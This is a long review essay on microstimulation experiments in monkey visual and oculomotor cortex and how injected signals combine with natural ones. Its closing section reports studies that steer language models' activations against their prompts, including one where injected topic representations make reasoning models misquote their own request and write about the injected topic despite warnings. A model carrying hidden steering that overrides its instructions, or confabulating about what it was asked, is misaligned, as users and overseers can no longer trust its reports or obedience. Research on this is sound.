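Response times provide more information about the readout but do not settle this question either. Ditterich, Mazurek and Shadlen (2003), in *Microstimulation of visual cortex affects the speed of perceptual decisions*, found that stimulation made monkeys choose the stimulated neurons' preferred direction more often. It also sped up decisions for that direction and slowed decisions for the opposite one. The brain therefore seems to treat activity in these neurons as evidence for one direction and against the other. A readout that subtracts one signal from the other would use both signals, but with only two answers available, its choices look the same as those of a readout that picks a winner.

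### Why some sites had no effect

Stimulation had no significant effect at 32 of the 62 sites in the 1990 experiment. The neurons there may have carried a weak motion signal, or the current may have failed to activate them. DeAngelis and Newsome found another possible reason.

Most MT neurons respond to depth as well as direction, because they are sensitive to binocular disparity, the small difference between the positions of an object's image in the two eyes. DeAngelis and Newsome measured this sensitivity at 102 sites in three monkeys, then stimulated the sites during the same kind of two-choice direction task. They set the depth of the dots to suit the neurons at each site, although depth was irrelevant to the answer.

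In two monkeys, stimulating sites that were strongly tuned to depth had little or no effect on direction choices, while stimulating weakly tuned sites had large effects. The correlations between depth tuning and the size of the effect were −0.69 and −0.52. In the third monkey the correlation was −0.025, and stimulation often affected choices at strongly tuned sites too.

Poor direction signals probably do not explain the difference. In 571 other recordings from MT, depth tuning had no significant correlation with direction tuning. One of the two monkeys also did a depth task, in which current instead had larger effects at strongly depth-tuned sites. Neurons at these sites could therefore influence behaviour, but their influence depended on what the monkey was judging.

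DeAngelis and Newsome suggest that the monkeys had different strategies for reading MT, and the third may have drawn on more of the available neurons. It needed less motion to reach the same accuracy, with an average threshold of 16.1% of the dots, compared with 21.5% and 22.8% for the others. With only three animals, this is weak evidence for their explanation. The broader result still matters for interpreting conflicts, because an injected signal that has no effect may have been added at a site that represents the relevant information but has little weight in the readout for that task.

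The result also makes it harder to say what signal the current injects. At depth-tuned sites where stimulation did affect direction choices, the effect tended to be larger when the dots were at the neurons' preferred depth. So the current may add a signal closer to "rightward motion in front of the screen" than to "rightward motion".

*A Causal Role for V5/MT Neurons Coding Motion-Disparity Conjunctions* tested this idea with a rotating cylinder made of two transparent sheets of dots. The sheets move in opposite directions, and their depths determine which way the cylinder appears to turn. A rightward signal that affected both depths equally should not change the reported rotation, because rightward motion is present whichever way the cylinder turns. To bias the reported rotation, the current has to add a signal that links a direction to a depth.

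### Several directions to choose from

Salzman and Newsome (1994) let monkeys choose among eight directions instead of two. The dots and the current could now signal different directions that weren't opposite, and the monkey could sometimes choose a direction between them. The monkeys tended to choose one of the two signaled directions. Salzman and Newsome concluded that the brain selects the direction with the strongest signal rather than averaging the two signals.

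A monkey that averages the two signals should often choose the answer midway between them, unless the signals are very unequal. Suppose the eight directions are 45° apart, the dots move at 0° and the electrical current signals motion at 90°. If the monkey averages the signals and chooses the nearest answer, it will choose 45° whenever the average falls between 22.5° and 67.5°. For a vector average with equal weights, this happens whenever neither signal is more than about 2.4 times as strong as the other.

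The test is less useful at other angles. If one of the eight directions matches the site's preferred direction, the other seven conflict with it. Two are only 45° away, with no available answer in between, so an average would look like a choice of one signal. One is 180° away, where the signals cancel, as in the two-choice task. That leaves two at 90° and two at 135°. Liu and Wang's simulated network rarely averages at 135°, so even a circuit that averages nearby signals might not do so there.

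The rarity of intermediate choices is therefore evidence against averaging in this task, but most of that evidence comes from the 90° conflicts. It is also evidence only about the final choice, so MT might still represent both directions, as V1 did for the two gratings in Busse and colleagues' experiment, with a later stage selecting between them.

### Following a moving target

Groh, Born and Newsome (1997), in *How is a sensory map read Out?*, measured monkeys' eye movements instead of asking for a judgement. When a moving target appears away from the centre of gaze, a monkey first makes a saccade, a rapid jump of the eyes towards it, and then follows it with a smooth movement called smooth pursuit. Both movements need an estimate of the target's velocity, as Groh, Born and Newsome (1996) explain in *A comparison of the effects of microstimulation in area MT on saccades*. The saccade has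 to allow for the distance the target will travel, and pursuit has to match the target's speed and direction.

The monkeys tracked a target with their eyes while current ran through the electrode in MT. The researchers could then compare the velocity that guided the eyes with the target's velocity and the velocity the current was expected to add. Because the response was continuous, it could fall between the two.

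The possible outcomes are easier to compare with a simple equation:

r = gv + u

Here v is the target's velocity, r is the velocity estimate that guides the eyes, g is the proportion of the target's velocity that still influences the eyes, and u is any velocity the current adds. Without current, g is 1 and u is 0. The table matches this equation to Groh and colleagues' categories and gives the number of experiments in each.

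| Outcome | Influence of the target, g | Added velocity, u | Pursuit | Saccades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector averaging | Reduced | Yes | 55 | 70 |
| Vector summation | Unchanged | Yes | 6 | 2 |
| Impaired motion processing | Reduced | No | 47 | 41 |
| No effect | Unchanged | No | 14 | 9 |
| Total | | | 122 | 122 |

Groh and colleagues concluded that both eye-movement systems usually compute a vector average, but the support for "usually" depends on which experiments one counts. Among the experiments that fitted either averaging or summation, averaging accounts for 90% for pursuit and 97% for saccades. Among all 122 experiments, it accounts for only 45% for pursuit and 57% for saccades.

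Leaving out sites where the current added no velocity is reasonable when studying which rule combines two velocity signals. But the impaired cases also cast doubt on the sites that seemed to show averaging. In the equation, averaging appears as an added velocity together with a reduced influence of the target. If current often reduces the target's influence for some other reason, simple summation at an impaired site will look like averaging.

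Suppose a target moves right at 10° per second and the current signals upward motion at 10° per second. If the later readout averages the two vectors equally, the result is 5° per second right and 5° per second up. A readout that only adds would give the same result if the current disrupted half of MT's response to the target and added an upward signal of 5° per second.

This concern appears serious, because current seems to weaken the response to the target even when there is no obvious second velocity to average with it. In pursuit, the target's influence fell in 55 of the 61 experiments where the current added a velocity (90%) and in 47 of the 61 where it added none (77%). For saccades, the figures are 97% and 82%.

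Some of the apparent impairment may also have been averaging. If the stimulated neurons signal a slow speed, averaging reduces the response to a fast target but adds little velocity. Suppose the injected signal has a speed of 2° per second and a weight of 30%. It adds only 0.6° per second, which may be too small to detect, while the target's contribution to eye velocity falls by 30%, so the result looks like impairment. If the injected signal amounts to "no motion", averaging and impairment have the same effect.

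Stimulation could also slow pursuit without any averaging. In *A sensory-motor decoder that transforms neural responses in extrastriate area MT*, Behling and Lisberger (2023) had monkeys follow a patch of dots and reduced the proportion that moved together. This lowered the overall response in MT but did not change the speed preferred by the most active neurons. They reproduced the eye movements with a readout that multiplies an estimate of speed by a separate gain, which falls when the MT response is weaker. Current that disrupts the visual response might reduce this gain and slow the eyes, even if the brain's estimate of the target's speed stayed the same.

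Differences between sites may add to the variety. Some MT neurons respond best to a small moving object, while others respond to motion across a wide area, such as the background. In *Segregation of object and background motion in visual area MT* (Born, Groh and colleagues, 2000), stimulating object-motion sites shifted pursuit eye movements in the neurons' preferred direction, whereas stimulating background-motion sites shifted them in the opposite direction. This makes sense if the brain treats background motion as evidence that the object is moving the other way. If the current reached both kinds of neurons, their directional effects could cancel while the current still disrupted the response to the target.

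However, Groh and colleagues found that the current could also make monkeys pursue a stationary target. Impairment alone cannot explain this, because a stationary target has no velocity to reduce. This is strong evidence that the current injected a velocity signal. The evidence for averaging is weaker, because it depends on explaining why the target's influence fell.

A better test would compare the speed implied by averaging with the speed that the stimulated neurons prefer. If g is 0.6 and the current adds 4° per second, averaging implies an injected signal with a weight of 0.4 and a speed of 10° per second. Averaging becomes more plausible if neurons at the site prefer speeds near 10° per second. If the implied and preferred speeds repeatedly differ across many sites, a combination of summation and impairment is more plausible.

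### Reporting any direction

Nichols and Newsome (2002) returned to judgements of motion but removed the fixed choices. According to Liu and Wang, who based their simulation on this experiment, the monkey watched the dots for one second and then looked at the point on a surrounding ring that matched their direction. The motion was very clear, with 80% of the dots moving together, so the monkey did not need the current to make up for a weak visual signal.

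They also estimated the injected direction from behaviour. On some trials, they applied the current while all the dots moved randomly, and used the monkey's median report as the direction signalled by the current. They used the median report on trials with clear motion and no current as the direction signalled by the dots. They could then count how many reports fell between the two medians when the signals conflicted. This is a better estimate than assuming that the injected signal exactly matches the neurons' preferred direction, although random dots still provide visual input.

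Nichols and Newsome concluded that MT neurons with preferred directions up to 140° apart could jointly influence the monkey's report, as averaging predicts. When the directions were nearly opposite, the reports suggested that the signals competed and one or the other determined the answer.

The wide angles are important because averaging at small angles is weak evidence about the readout. In *Structure and Function of Visual Area MT*, Born and Bradley (2005) describe two ways the brain could turn activity across MT into a direction. It could use the preferred direction of the most active neurons or the average across the whole population. They argue that the first should produce reports near one of the signals, and the second reports between them.

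This argument works only when the two signals create separate peaks. Suppose each signal produces a bell-shaped pattern of activity across neurons, with the typical MT width of 90°. If the signals are equally strong and 90° apart, activity midway between them is about 94% as high as at the peaks. With a little noise, the most active neuron could easily be in the middle, so both readouts would give intermediate reports. At 140° apart, activity at the midpoint is only about 37% as high as at the peaks. An intermediate report is then hard to explain unless the readout combines activity from both peaks.

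If current activates a narrower range of neurons, as Liu and Wang assume, the peaks would separate at smaller angles. Either way, averaging at wide angles is better evidence for pooling than averaging at narrow angles.

The apparent competition between signals in nearly opposite directions is hard to interpret because vector averaging can produce something similar. Suppose the two signals are 170° apart. If the dots' signal is twice as strong as the current's, the average points only 10° away from the dots' direction. If the current's signal is twice as strong instead, the average points 160° away from the dots' direction, close to the current's. When the signals are 90° apart, the same change in strength moves the average only from 27° to 63° away from the dots' direction.

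If the relative strengths of two nearly opposite signals vary enough between trials, averaging them can produce many reports near each signal's direction and few in between. At exactly 180°, every average points in the direction of the stronger signal. The change near 140° might therefore reflect competition between groups of neurons or the geometry of vector averaging. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to know how much the signal strengths varied, or test whether the reports still cluster when the strengths are almost equal.

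The claim that averaging extends to 140° also needs some caution. Nichols and Newsome used the index described earlier, and Liu and Wang report that at intermediate angles it levelled off between pure averaging and pure winner-take-all, both in the monkeys and in their simulation. If the simulated trials were a mixture of the two, the plateau would mean that only about 35% of them were averages. The index therefore rules out pure winner-take-all at these angles but doesn't show that most reports were true averages.

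Born and Bradley also raise the possibility that the monkey sees two directions at once and, because it can report only one, deliberately chooses a point between them. They note that there is no evidence for this. If it did happen, the averaging would reflect the monkey's strategy for answering and would not show that it perceived a single intermediate direction.

### Format, angle or readout

Response format seems to best explain why the 1994 and 2002 experiments disagree. In both, monkeys judged the direction of moving dots and answered with eye movements. When they had eight alternatives, their choices favoured one signal, but when they answered on a ring, their choices often fell between the two signals.

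The small set of permitted answers probably changed how the brain used the activity in MT, rather than simply hiding the averages. In the 1994 experiment, a monkey that averaged two signals 90° apart could have chosen the direction between them. Zohary, Scase and Braddick (1996), in *Integration across directions in dynamic random dot displays*, similarly found that people viewing displays with many directions of motion could base their judgments on different aspects of the activity in a cortical area, depending on the task.

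This could happen as it does in Liu and Wang's model, where visible targets create competing bumps of activity before the motion signal arrives. But that cannot fully explain Newsome's experiments, because in the two-choice task the targets appeared only after the dots had disappeared, too late to affect the circuit while the monkey was watching the motion. The monkey might still have prepared for the permitted answers, which it would have learned over many trials. It also had a reason to commit to one of them, since a monkey that is unsure whether it saw 0° or 90° gains nothing by choosing 45° if only the exact direction earns a reward.

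The angle between the signals can account for the change within the 2002 experiment, where the response format stayed the same but averaging changed to apparent competition as the signals became nearly opposite. It cannot easily explain why the eight-choice and ring experiments gave different results at 90°, unless the current or the motion was much stronger in one than in the other. The strength of the motion matters because a signal much weaker than the other may have too little weight to produce an intermediate choice.

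Nichols and Newsome found averaging in judgements of direction, and they could also influence these judgements when the monkey answered with its hand, so explaining averaging does not require a special readout for eye movements. In their later ring experiment, Ruff and colleagues also found averaging in MT but winner-take-all in dlPFC, so a continuous format does not guarantee averaging.

Different readouts do help to explain other results. Groh and colleagues found that stimulating a site usually affected pursuit and saccades similarly, with some striking exceptions. Averaging fitted 70 experiments for saccades but only 55 for pursuit, so at least 15 experiments must have fitted averaging for saccades but not for pursuit. Some of these differences could come from measurement noise. In the clearest exceptions, though, the same current in the same neurons affected the two movements differently,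 which suggests that the pursuit and saccade systems read MT somewhat independently. The influence of depth-tuned sites also changed with the monkey and the task, which supports the same interpretation.

The case for response format would be stronger if researchers had compared eight choices with a ring using the same sites, current and motion. Mixing the two kinds of trial and telling the monkey how to answer only after the dots disappeared would keep it from preparing for one format while watching. If the monkey still avoided the middle answer on the eight-choice trials, the difference would have to arise late, when the brain turned its record of the motion into an answer. If it chose the middle answer as often as it pointed there on the ring, that would suggest that knowing the format in advance had changed how it processed the motion.

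## Stimulating areas for eye movements, decisions and detection

In the MT experiments, the current entered the same area, but the outcome varied with the task. Ruff and colleagues instead kept the task the same and passed current into either MT or dlPFC. The outcome depended on the area, and they attribute this difference to how each area combines different kinds of information.

### One task, two areas

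The monkeys answered on the ring described earlier and earned more juice for more accurate answers. Looking at one coloured region of the ring increased the reward, and looking at another reduced it. These regions moved from trial to trial, and the meaning of the colours changed without warning between blocks of trials. A monkey could therefore earn more by shifting its answer from the true direction towards the high-reward region, if it did not lose too much accuracy. Over 27 sessions and 41,106 choices, the two monkeys' answers followed the motion but leaned towards the larger reward.

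Ruff and colleagues could decode both motion and reward from both areas, but the areas combined them differently. Suppose two coordinates summarise an area's activity. In a separable format, motion changes one coordinate and reward changes the other, so a later stage can read the direction of motion without knowing the reward. In a joint format, both change the same coordinate. A value of 3 might then be the sum of 3 from motion and 0 from reward, or of 2 from motion and 1 from reward, so the same activity can stand for different directions in different reward conditions.

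To measure the format, Ruff and colleagues found the dimension of population activity that varied most with motion and the one that varied most with reward, then calculated the angle between them. Across 15 sessions with recordings from both areas, the angle was larger in MT, so motion and reward were more separable there. The difference is one of degree, and recordings from single neurons would not have revealed it. In a simulation, neurons with the same direction tuning could produce either format, depending only on how reward modulated each one.

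Ruff and colleagues then built an artificial network from two recurrent modules. They trained the first, which stood for MT, to output the direction of motion and the location of the high-reward region separately. They then froze its connections and trained the second, which stood for dlPFC, to estimate the reward for every possible choice. The network's answer was the direction with the highest estimated reward.

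Activating units in the MT-like module moved the network's answer part of the way towards the units' preferred direction, as long as that direction was less than about 150° from the dots' direction. Activating units in the dlPFC-like module made the network answer with the dots' direction on some trials and the units' preferred direction on others, with almost no answers in between. The reward condition changed the effect of activating units in the dlPFC-like module but not in the MT-like module.

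The monkeys behaved as the network predicted. When Ruff and colleagues stimulated 50 sites in MT, choices fell between the dots' direction and the site's preferred direction. When they stimulated 33 sites in dlPFC, choices formed two clusters, one at the site's preferred direction and one where the monkey would have looked without the current.

Ruff and colleagues tested whether this difference could be explained by the current being much stronger relative to the dots in one area. They reduced the percentage of dots that moved together. With weaker motion, choices during MT stimulation moved closer to the site's preferred direction. During dlPFC stimulation, the monkey chose the site's preferred direction on more trials, but the choices still formed two clusters. These changes are what would be expected from averaging in MT and a trial-by-trial mixture in dlPFC, so they are strong evidence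 that the two outcomes differ in kind.

### Does the format explain the outcome?

Ruff and colleagues conclude that the format of a representation is causally linked to its function. Their network supports this, because it predicted the two clusters and the effect of reward before the stimulation experiments. However, the experiments changed the activity in each area without changing its format. MT and dlPFC also differ in their connections and in how close they are to the response, so format may not be the cause.

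The network has the same problem. Its dlPFC-like module assigns a value to every possible answer, and the next step picks the answer with the highest value. Suppose the dots create a bell-shaped bump of value at 0° and the injection adds an equal bump at 100°. If each bump has a standard deviation of 30°, the total has two peaks, and a little noise determines which is higher. If the standard deviation is 60°, the bumps merge into one peak at 50°, and the network gives an intermediate answer. The same format and readout can therefore produce either winner-take-all or averaging, depending on the width of the bumps.

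The effect of reward seems to be better evidence for a joint format. Stimulating dlPFC had much more influence when the site's preferred direction matched the high-reward region than when it matched the low-reward region. The reward condition made little difference to the effect of stimulating MT. If the same activity has a different meaning in each reward condition, adding a fixed pattern of activity should have a different effect in each.

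A possible alternative to a joint format is that reward and current each add a fixed amount to the log-odds of choosing the site's preferred direction. For example, the log-odds might start at −4, with the high-reward region adding 2, the low-reward region subtracting 2, and the current always adding 3.

| Reward at the site's preferred direction | Chosen without current | Chosen with current | Difference |
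|---|---|---|---|
| Increased | 12% | 73% | 61 points |
| Unchanged | 2% | 27% | 25 points |
| Decreased | 0.2% | 5% | 4 points |

The current looks far more effective when reward favours the same choice, even though its contribution to the log-odds stays the same. Ruff and colleagues compared proportions of choices, so an effect like this could have contributed to their result. To test for a joint format, they could check whether the current's contribution to the log-odds also changes with reward.

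The stage of processing might also explain the effect of reward. Ten years earlier, Cicmil and Krug had predicted that reward and microstimulation should interact differently in different areas, depending on where the brain represents reward and combines it with other information, though they did not mention separable or joint formats. Cicmil, Cumming and colleagues (2015) found that reward can change the effect of stimulating visual cortex on perceptual decisions, so the independence that Ruff and colleagues saw in MT may not hold in every task.

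Sessions without reward scaling give the clearest sign that the format doesn't fully explain the results. In the main experiment, stimulating MT always produced averaging, even at angles where earlier studies had found winner-take-all and where the network's own averaging broke down. When Ruff and colleagues removed the reward scaling, they occasionally saw winner-take-all in MT if the two directions were more than 150° apart. They suggest that reward scaling had encouraged the monkeys to shift their choices towards larger rewards, even when the motion favoured a different answer. If so, the monkeys' strategy affected the outcome. The apparent switch could also come from the geometry of averaging nearly opposite vectors.

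It's also uncertain what signal the current injected into dlPFC. In most experiments, the MT neurons responded to the part of the screen with the dots, while the dlPFC neurons responded to part of the ring. The injected signal in dlPFC might therefore have meant "look there" rather than "the dots are moving that way". Ruff and colleagues addressed half of this problem by stimulating MT neurons that responded to the location of the ring. This had no systematic effect, so stimulating neurons that respond to part of the ring is not enough to attract the eyes there. To address the other half, they would need to stimulate dlPFC neurons that respond to the location of the dots.

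A direct test of whether the format matters would vary it within one area. The angle between the motion and reward dimensions presumably differs between sessions and animals. If the format matters, MT stimulation should produce more two-peaked choices when this angle is small. The test is easier in artificial networks because researchers can train modules with different formats but the same position and final choice rule.

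### Closer to the eye movement

Perhaps dlPFC stimulation produces a winner-take-all outcome because dlPFC is closer to the response. The eyes can go to only one place at a time, so a late stage might have to select a single destination. The superior colliculus, a structure below the cortex that helps turn sensory information into commands for saccades, is a good place to test this idea.

Stimulating a location on the colliculus's map evokes a saccade whose direction and size depend on the location. In *Order of operations for decoding superior colliculus activity for saccade generation*, Katnani and Gandhi (2011) stimulated 26 pairs of sites in three monkeys. When they stimulated both sites of a pair at once, the monkey made a saccade that combined the two movements. When they raised the current or the pulse frequency at one site and kept the other constant, the saccades landed at a range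 of endpoints between the two original ones.

The pattern of the endpoints also showed where in the processing the averaging takes place. The colliculus's map is distorted, with much more tissue for small saccades than for large ones. Katnani and Gandhi describe it with these equations:

H = A e^(u/Bᵤ) cos(v/Bᵥ) − A

V = A e^(u/Bᵤ) sin(v/Bᵥ)

Here u and v are positions on the map in millimetres, H and V are the horizontal and vertical parts of the saccade in degrees, A is 3°, Bᵤ is 1.4 mm and Bᵥ is 1.8 mm.

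Suppose one site evokes a saccade 15° right and 15° up, and the other evokes one 15° right and 15° down. The equations place these sites 2.5 mm apart. If the brain averages the two saccades, the eyes land 15° to the right. If it averages the positions on the map and then converts the result into a saccade, they land 20.4° to the right. If it adds the two saccades as vectors, they land 30° to the right.

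As one site's contribution grows, averaging the saccades moves the endpoint along a straight line, while averaging the positions on the map moves it along a curve. The endpoints formed a straight line for nearly every pair, so the averaging seems to happen after the conversion into eye-movement vectors. The point halfway between the two sites on the map may therefore have no special role. Katnani and Gandhi did not set out to distinguish averaging from summation, and they note that summation models can make very similar predictions. But a summation model must limit the total in some way to match endpoints that fall between the two original ones.

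Stimulating an area close to the motor output therefore does not guarantee a winner-take-all result. But the comparison with dlPFC is only partial, because both signals in the colliculus were artificial and no visual target was present when the current began. The evoked saccades also differed in direction by at most 105°, so the experiment did not test nearly opposite commands.

### Competition between the frontal eye fields

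Studies of the frontal eye fields provide direct evidence of the kind of inhibition that could produce a winner. Each hemisphere has one field, which mainly directs the eyes towards the opposite side. In two monkeys, Schlag, Dassonville and Schlag-Rey (1998) stimulated one field while recording from single cells in the other (*Interaction of the Two Frontal Eye Fields Before Saccade Onset*).

For each cell, they found the saccade that made it fire most. They then had the monkey begin that saccade towards a visual target and stimulated the opposite frontal eye field while the cell was active. This created a conflict between a natural command and an injected one. This timing also made inhibition easier to see, because many cells were nearly silent when the eyes were still.

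Of the 71 cells, the current inhibited 26 (37%), excited 14 (20%) and had no visible effect on 25 (35%). The other six were excited or inhibited depending on which saccade the current produced. Inhibition usually began within 5 to 20 milliseconds of the start of the current. Excitation could occur even when the current was too weak to move the eyes, so it probably came from connections between the areas rather than from feedback about the movement.

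The effect depended on the angle between the cell's preferred saccade and the one represented by the stimulated site. Below 40°, the current excited 70% of cells. Between 40° and 120°, it most often inhibited them (44%), and above 120°, it most often had no effect (47%). So similar commands tend to reinforce each other and different ones often suppress each other, but the suppression isn't necessarily strongest between opposite commands. Schlag and colleagues classified the cells by inspecting their activity and used currents just strong enough to evoke saccades reliably, so some of the apparently unaffected cells may have been weakly inhibited.

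Schlag and colleagues suggest that these connections could produce a winner-take-all outcome by silencing conflicting commands. Their data show suppressed natural activity in many cells, but they did not ask monkeys to choose between the two signals. The pattern resembles the local excitation and wider inhibition in Liu and Wang's network. If dlPFC has similar connections, they could explain the two-peaked choices without reference to how dlPFC combines motion and reward.

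These connections may also help explain why dlPFC shows winner-take-all while the colliculus shows averaging. Schlag and colleagues found that stimulating a frontal eye field excited cells in the colliculus that preferred the evoked saccade and inhibited the others. Competition in the cortex might therefore normally prevent two strong commands from reaching the colliculus together. Passing current through two electrodes in the colliculus bypasses that competition. The resulting average would then be a real property of the readout, but under conditions that rarely occur in natural behaviour.

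A saccade command can also change how the brain uses signals from elsewhere. Lisberger and Ferrera's monkeys switched from averaging to near winner-take-all pursuit after a saccade to one of the two spots. *Interactions between Saccades and Smooth Pursuit Eye Movements in Marmosets* describes the same switch in macaques that could choose which of two targets to track.

This timing could mean that a single earlier decision controls both movements, or that the saccade itself switches pursuit to one target. Gardner and Lisberger distinguished these possibilities by evoking a saccade to one of the targets with electrical current. Pursuit then adopted that target's velocity, although the monkey had not chosen the target. This is good evidence that the saccade system can cause the switch from averaging to selection. The result also makes it harder to infer a fixed combination rule from motion signals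 in MT, because a command from outside MT can change the rule within a single trial.

### Adding evidence or changing the total

Stimulating a different stage of processing can also change the size and timing of the effect. Cicmil and Krug describe an experiment that compared stimulating MT with stimulating the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), which seems to accumulate evidence for an eye movement. Monkeys judged the direction of moving dots and answered when they were ready. MT stimulation affected their choices more than LIP stimulation did, but LIP stimulation had a larger effect on response times relative to its effect on choices.

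A simple model of evidence accumulation explains this. Let k be the evidence that the dots supply per second. MT stimulation adds m to that rate, while LIP stimulation adds a fixed amount b to the total. After T seconds, the total evidence is

E = (k + m)T + b

If m is 1 per second and b is 0.5, the LIP injection has the larger effect after 0.2 seconds (0.5 compared with 0.2). After one second, the MT injection has twice the effect of the LIP injection. Two injections at different stages can therefore have different effects even if both represent the same direction in the same way.

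The model also suggests testing Ruff and colleagues' explanation by varying how long the monkey watches the dots and when the current begins. If the stage matters, these changes should alter the relative influence of MT and dlPFC stimulation. If only the format matters, they might change the size of each effect but should not change whether the choices form one cluster or two.

### When dlPFC resists the current

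Stimulating dlPFC does not always produce a winner-take-all outcome, and sometimes it changes behaviour very little. In *Robustness of working memory to prefrontal cortex microstimulation*, Soldado-Magraner, Minai and colleagues (2025) trained two monkeys to remember which of four targets had appeared and look at its location after a delay. Partway through the delay, they applied a 150-millisecond burst of current through one or two electrodes in an implanted array. They used 25 stimulation patterns in total.

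Immediately after stimulation, activity had changed in about 58% of recorded units in one monkey and 50% in the other. Some units lost almost all their selectivity for the remembered target, and others became more selective. By the end of the analysed period, about 13% of units in one monkey and 14% in the other were still affected.

Stimulation did not significantly affect the accuracy of the monkeys' saccades or how often they missed the target. They responded about 3 milliseconds later on average, which was statistically significant but small compared with a typical response time of about 180 milliseconds.

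Soldado-Magraner and colleagues trained classifiers to identify the remembered target from the recorded activity. The classifiers were about as accurate on trials with stimulation as on trials without it, so the population still carried information about the target despite large changes in many individual units.

The researchers also compared how stimulation affected two sets of four dimensions within the population activity. The first captured the strongest shared changes among the units when there was no stimulation. Stimulation significantly changed activity in these dimensions in 74% of the conditions in one monkey and 100% in the other. The second, which they call the memory subspace, held a stable signal about the target. Stimulation significantly changed activity there in only 25% and 12% of the conditions, and these figures fell to 1% and 0% by the end.

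Soldado-Magraner and colleagues chose the memory subspace partly for its resistance to stimulation, so its small response to the current is less impressive than it looks. The existence of such a subspace is still informative. A more independent test used a classifier based on trials without stimulation, with chance accuracy at 25%. In one monkey, the classifier's accuracy fell from 57% before the current to 48% just afterwards, then recovered to 54%. In the other, it fell from 57% to 39% and stayed there, although the estimates for that monkey were uncertain. The second result suggests that the current damaged some of the stable signal, even if the monkey could still answer correctly.

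The results also limit the role dlPFC could play in winner-take-all. In a network with a separate stable state for each target, a strong enough push can move the activity into the wrong state, where it stays. Soldado-Magraner and colleagues found that the current sometimes pushed activity towards the pattern for another target, but the activity didn't settle there, and the monkeys rarely looked at the wrong target. So in this task, dlPFC did not behave like a network that the current could switch from one stable state to another.

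This may not contradict the two-peaked choices that Ruff and colleagues found. The current in the memory experiment ended at least 600 milliseconds before the monkey could respond, which gave the network time to recover. Soldado-Magraner and colleagues note that stimulation throughout the delay affected behaviour in earlier studies. They also chose their electrodes at random, so many of the injections may not have signalled any particular target. An unchanged response doesn't show that the natural signal overrode a conflicting injected one unless there is evidence that the injection alone would favour a different answer.

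Monkeys may also learn to compensate for stimulation. *Neural mechanisms underlying robust target selection in response to microstimulation* reports that after stimulation in the eye-movement system, monkeys were biased away from the stimulated target on later trials without current. The bias faded with time since the last stimulation, and recent rewards affected it. Cicmil and Krug describe a similar effect in the original MT experiments, where choices on trials without current shifted towards the stimulated neurons' non-preferred direction.

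This matters for experiments that mix trials with and without current and measure the effect as the difference between them. If a monkey would normally choose the preferred direction on 50% of trials, but compensation lowers this to 40% without current and the current raises it to 65%, the measured effect is 25 percentage points, although choices with current are only 15 points above normal. Compensation could distort the size of the effects Ruff and colleagues measured, but it would not easily explain why only dlPFC stimulation produced two clusters.

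### Detecting signals in V1

Detection tasks test whether adding a second signal helps at all. In the V1 experiment described earlier, Ghose and Maunsell (2012) used currents of 1 to 20 microamps. Detection depended on the sum of the two currents when the sites were close together, but only on the stronger site when they were farther apart.

A common way to describe rules between these extremes uses an exponent n:

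I = (I₁ⁿ + I₂ⁿ)^(1/n)

Here I₁ and I₂ are the two currents, and I is the single current that would be equally easy to detect. When n = 1, I is the sum of the two currents, and as n grows, I approaches the larger of them.

| Rule | Two currents of 10 microamps are equivalent to |
|---|---|
| Sum, n = 1 | 20 microamps |
| n = 2 | 14.1 microamps |
| n = 4 | 11.9 microamps |
| Maximum | 10 microamps |

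Nearby sites clearly differ from distant ones on this scale, but distinguishing a true maximum from a rule with a high exponent requires precise measurements. If the data cannot separate the last two rows, "maximum-like" is a safer description than "maximum".

The result at larger separations could occur without either site suppressing the other, if the monkey reports a signal whenever activity at either site crosses a threshold. Suppose the monkey detects each current alone on half the trials. If the noise at each site is independent, at least one site should cross the threshold on 75% of trials with both currents, rather than the 50% that a strict maximum predicts. If the noise is shared, this benefit could disappear. A second site might therefore add no benefit because of suppression, shared noise or a monkey that attends to only one site.

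The distance between the sites cannot be the whole explanation either. In the colliculus, two sites that evoke saccades 90° apart are about 2.5 mm from each other according to the equations, yet stimulating such pairs produced combined movements. The tasks required different readouts, since detection only requires registering that something happened, while an eye movement needs a direction and a size.

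Ghose and Maunsell combined two injected signals, so their result does not show how V1 combines an injected signal with a natural one. *Similar neural and perceptual masking effects of low-power optogenetic stimulation* tested this more directly. Monkeys tried to detect a visual target while the researchers used light to activate V1 neurons they had made light-sensitive. Weak stimulation of the relevant part of V1 made the target harder to detect. The researchers could account for this with a sublinear interaction, in which the response to both signals together is smaller than the sum of the separate responses.

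A sublinear response can make a target harder to detect even if the target increases the total activity. Suppose a total input of x produces a response of x / (x + 10), and the target has a strength of 5. The target alone raises the response from 0 to 0.33. If an injected signal of strength 10 is already present, the target raises the response only from 0.50 to 0.60. The combined response is larger than either response alone, but the monkey has a much smaller difference to detect.

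Under a strict maximum rule, the target would add nothing once the injected signal was at least as strong. Measuring responses at several light intensities could distinguish this from the gradual loss that a sublinear response predicts. For example, with an injected signal of strength 5, the target would still add 0.17 under the sublinear rule but nothing under the maximum rule. Researchers would need to match the strengths of the two signals in V1 activity, because they cannot determine which is stronger from detection performance alone.

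## Steering a language model against its prompt

*Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control* (2026) tested steering against the prompt in three models that write code. The prompts explicitly requested one programming language or library, while the steering vectors favoured a competing one. Steering could often override the request when the vector favoured a common option, such as Python or the numerical library NumPy. It was weaker and less consistent for rarer options, such as the plotting library Seaborn.

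The model's existing preferences may explain this pattern. Suppose steering adds 3 to the log-odds of using the steered library and the prompt subtracts 2.5. The model will use that library 82% of the time if its existing preference adds another 1, but only 38% of the time if its preference subtracts 1. The vectors for rare libraries may also be less accurate, since the model was trained on less code that uses them. A program normally uses only one plotting library, so this is effectively another two-choice task.

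### Injections that overrode the request

The haiku experiment in Yang Ou's *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* produced a much more one-sided result. Ou paired each of eight requested topics with a different injected one and tested six reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The injected signal was a representation that the model itself forms when it is about to write on the injected topic. Ou added it only while the model processed the prompt, so the steering had stopped by the time the model began to write.

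When Ou had the models quote their request word for word, they named the injected topic in 47 of the 48 combinations of model and topic pair. Ou could score the haikus of only four models, because the other two usually ran out of space before finishing one. Those four wrote about the injected topic in 95 of 96 samples. The three samples from each combination were nearly always the same, so the 96 samples are closer to 32 independent tests.

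The effect was specific to the injected topic. In one model, words for that topic received an average probability of 0.84 at each position in the answer, compared with 0.05 when Ou injected a different topic.

Ou also added warnings to the prompt. The table shows what the four models then wrote about.

| Warning in the prompt | Injected topic only | Both topics | Requested topic only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
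| None | 99% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Something is off | 80% | 10% | 4% | 5% |
| Re-read the request | 77% | 13% | 4% | 6% |
| The requested topic, named again | 92% | 5% | 3% | 0% |

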